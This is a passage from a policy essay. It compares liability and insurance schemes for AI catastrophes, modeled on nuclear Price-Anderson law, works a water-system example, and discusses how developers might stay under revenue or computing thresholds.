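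Suppose the law gave the start-up a smaller insurance duty of $50 million, the most that specialist AI insurers now sell to one customer. The residents could then collect $70 million from the start-up and its insurer. Trout expects frontier developers to pay annual premiums of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. At that rate, the start-up's premium would be $3 million to $5 million a year, which many start-ups couldn't afford.

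An insurer would at least ask how the start-up had tested its system. But its own claims wouldn't give it enough reason to insist on the safeguard, which would save it only $25,000 a year. An AI version of the nuclear population factor could help by requiring the start-up to carry more insurance for a system that controls a city's water than for one that writes the water company's letters, even if both used the same model.

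Like a small reactor operator, the start-up could buy some insurance and pay for federal indemnity above it. If it had $50 million of insurance and $500 million of indemnity, the residents would get $550 million and the start-up would survive. The safeguard would save the insurer and the government $275,000 a year, more than the safeguard costs.

The fee would have to be much higher than the nuclear one. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the standard charge is $30 a year per megawatt of heat, so a reactor that produces 100 megawatts pays $3,000 a year for up to $500 million of protection. That price would be fair if the chance of a claim for the full amount was about 1 in 167,000 a year. A fair price for the start-up would be about $500,000.

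Copying the nuclear cap could also leave the residents worse off. Price-Anderson limits the combined liability of everyone involved, so if Congress set the limit for small companies at $550 million, the residents couldn't collect the other $1.45 billion from the developer, even if they proved it was careless. Congress could avoid this by capping only the start-up's liability.

The developer's coverage could instead extend to the start-up through omnibus protection, as a reactor operator's coverage extends to its suppliers. If the developer had $500 million of insurance and a $15 billion pool behind it, the residents would get the full $2 billion.

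| Treatment | What the residents would collect | Who would pay | Yearly saving from the safeguard for those who pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tort law | $20 million, unless they won against the developer | The start-up | $10,000 |
| $50 million insurance duty | $70 million, unless they won against the developer | The start-up and its insurer | $35,000 |
| Government cover for a fee | $550 million | The insurer and the government | $275,000 |
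| Omnibus protection | $2 billion | The developer's insurer and the pool | $1 million |

Omnibus protection is best for the residents. Under it, the people who pay have the strongest reason to want the safeguard but are the least able to get it installed. A reactor operator chooses its suppliers and can inspect their work, but a developer that publishes a model may never learn that the start-up exists. The start-up would pay nothing after an accident, so it would have even less reason to be careful than under ordinary tort law.

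The developer could respond by offering its next model only through its own servers, where it can see what customers do and cut off their access. If the start-up had built on a model from a developer outside the scheme, such as a foreign company, there would be no coverage for it to share.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes something close to omnibus protection, but without the insurance. The developer would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes caused by the start-up's version of its model. The developer would have a strong incentive to argue that nobody could have foreseen a start-up connecting the model to a water supply, especially if it had warned users against doing so.

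A combination would probably work best. The start-up would carry a modest policy that paid first, and the developer's coverage would pay the rest. In the example, the start-up's insurer would pay $50 million, the developer's insurer $500 million and the pool $1.45 billion. The pool could also recover money from the start-up if it had ignored published safety rules. The amount recovered would be small, but the risk of losing the company might make its owners more careful.

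Officials would struggle to find every start-up that fine-tunes a model, and most of them do nothing dangerous. It would be easier to require customers to check that their suppliers are insured, in fields where a fault could hurt many people. A city, for example, could buy an AI system for its water supply only from a company that showed proof of insurance. The government already knows who runs the water plants, hospitals and power grids, so it wouldn't need a register of everyone who had downloaded a model.

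### Splitting up or staying small

Companies can also arrange their business to stay below a threshold. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that companies' efforts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in American industries by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. Small companies may have multiplied for other reasons too, but large companies have a clear incentive to move their most dangerous work into small ones, because this puts their other assets out of victims' reach.

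California has partly prevented developers from avoiding coverage by splitting into smaller companies. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) combines the revenue of affiliates, which are companies where one controls the other or the same owner controls both. If a developer with $800 million of revenue split into two subsidiaries with $400 million each, both would still count as large. But because the rule depends on control, a technology company that owned 40% of a developer, supplied its computing power and sold its models might not count as an affiliate.

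Adding up affiliates' revenue also doesn't make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts. A developer could train its models in a subsidiary that owned almost nothing, and the subsidiary would still count as large because of its parent's revenue. That is enough for a disclosure law, but a liability scheme would also have to make the parent guarantee the subsidiary's insurance and pool payments.

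Computing thresholds are easier to avoid than revenue thresholds. A developer could stop a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and make up the lost capability with distillation or by letting the model work longer on each question. It could also train five specialized models, each below the threshold, and sell them as one product. A law could count all the computing behind a product, including the computing used to train any models distilled into it, but often only the developer would have the records.

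The incentive to stay small depends on how much a developer's costs jump when it crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer that reaches $500 million of revenue must buy a $300 million policy and secure a $750 million pool share with a letter of credit. At Trout's prices for the policy and a 1% fee for the letter, that would cost $25.5 million to $37.5 million a year. If the developer earned 20 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, it would need roughly $130 million to $190 million of extra revenue to cover that cost.

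Few AI companies would turn down growth like that for long, since many hope to multiply their revenue rather than add a few percent. They would be more tempted to delay a large training run or sell off a division. Congress could reduce the temptation by raising a company's obligations gradually. A developer with $510 million of revenue would pay into the pool on only the last $10 million, and its required insurance would increase in small steps. Nuclear law does this for reactors below 100 megawatts, where each extra kilowatt adds $185 to $370 to the required insurance, up to a limit. But at 100 megawatts, the requirement jumps from at most $74 million to $500 million.
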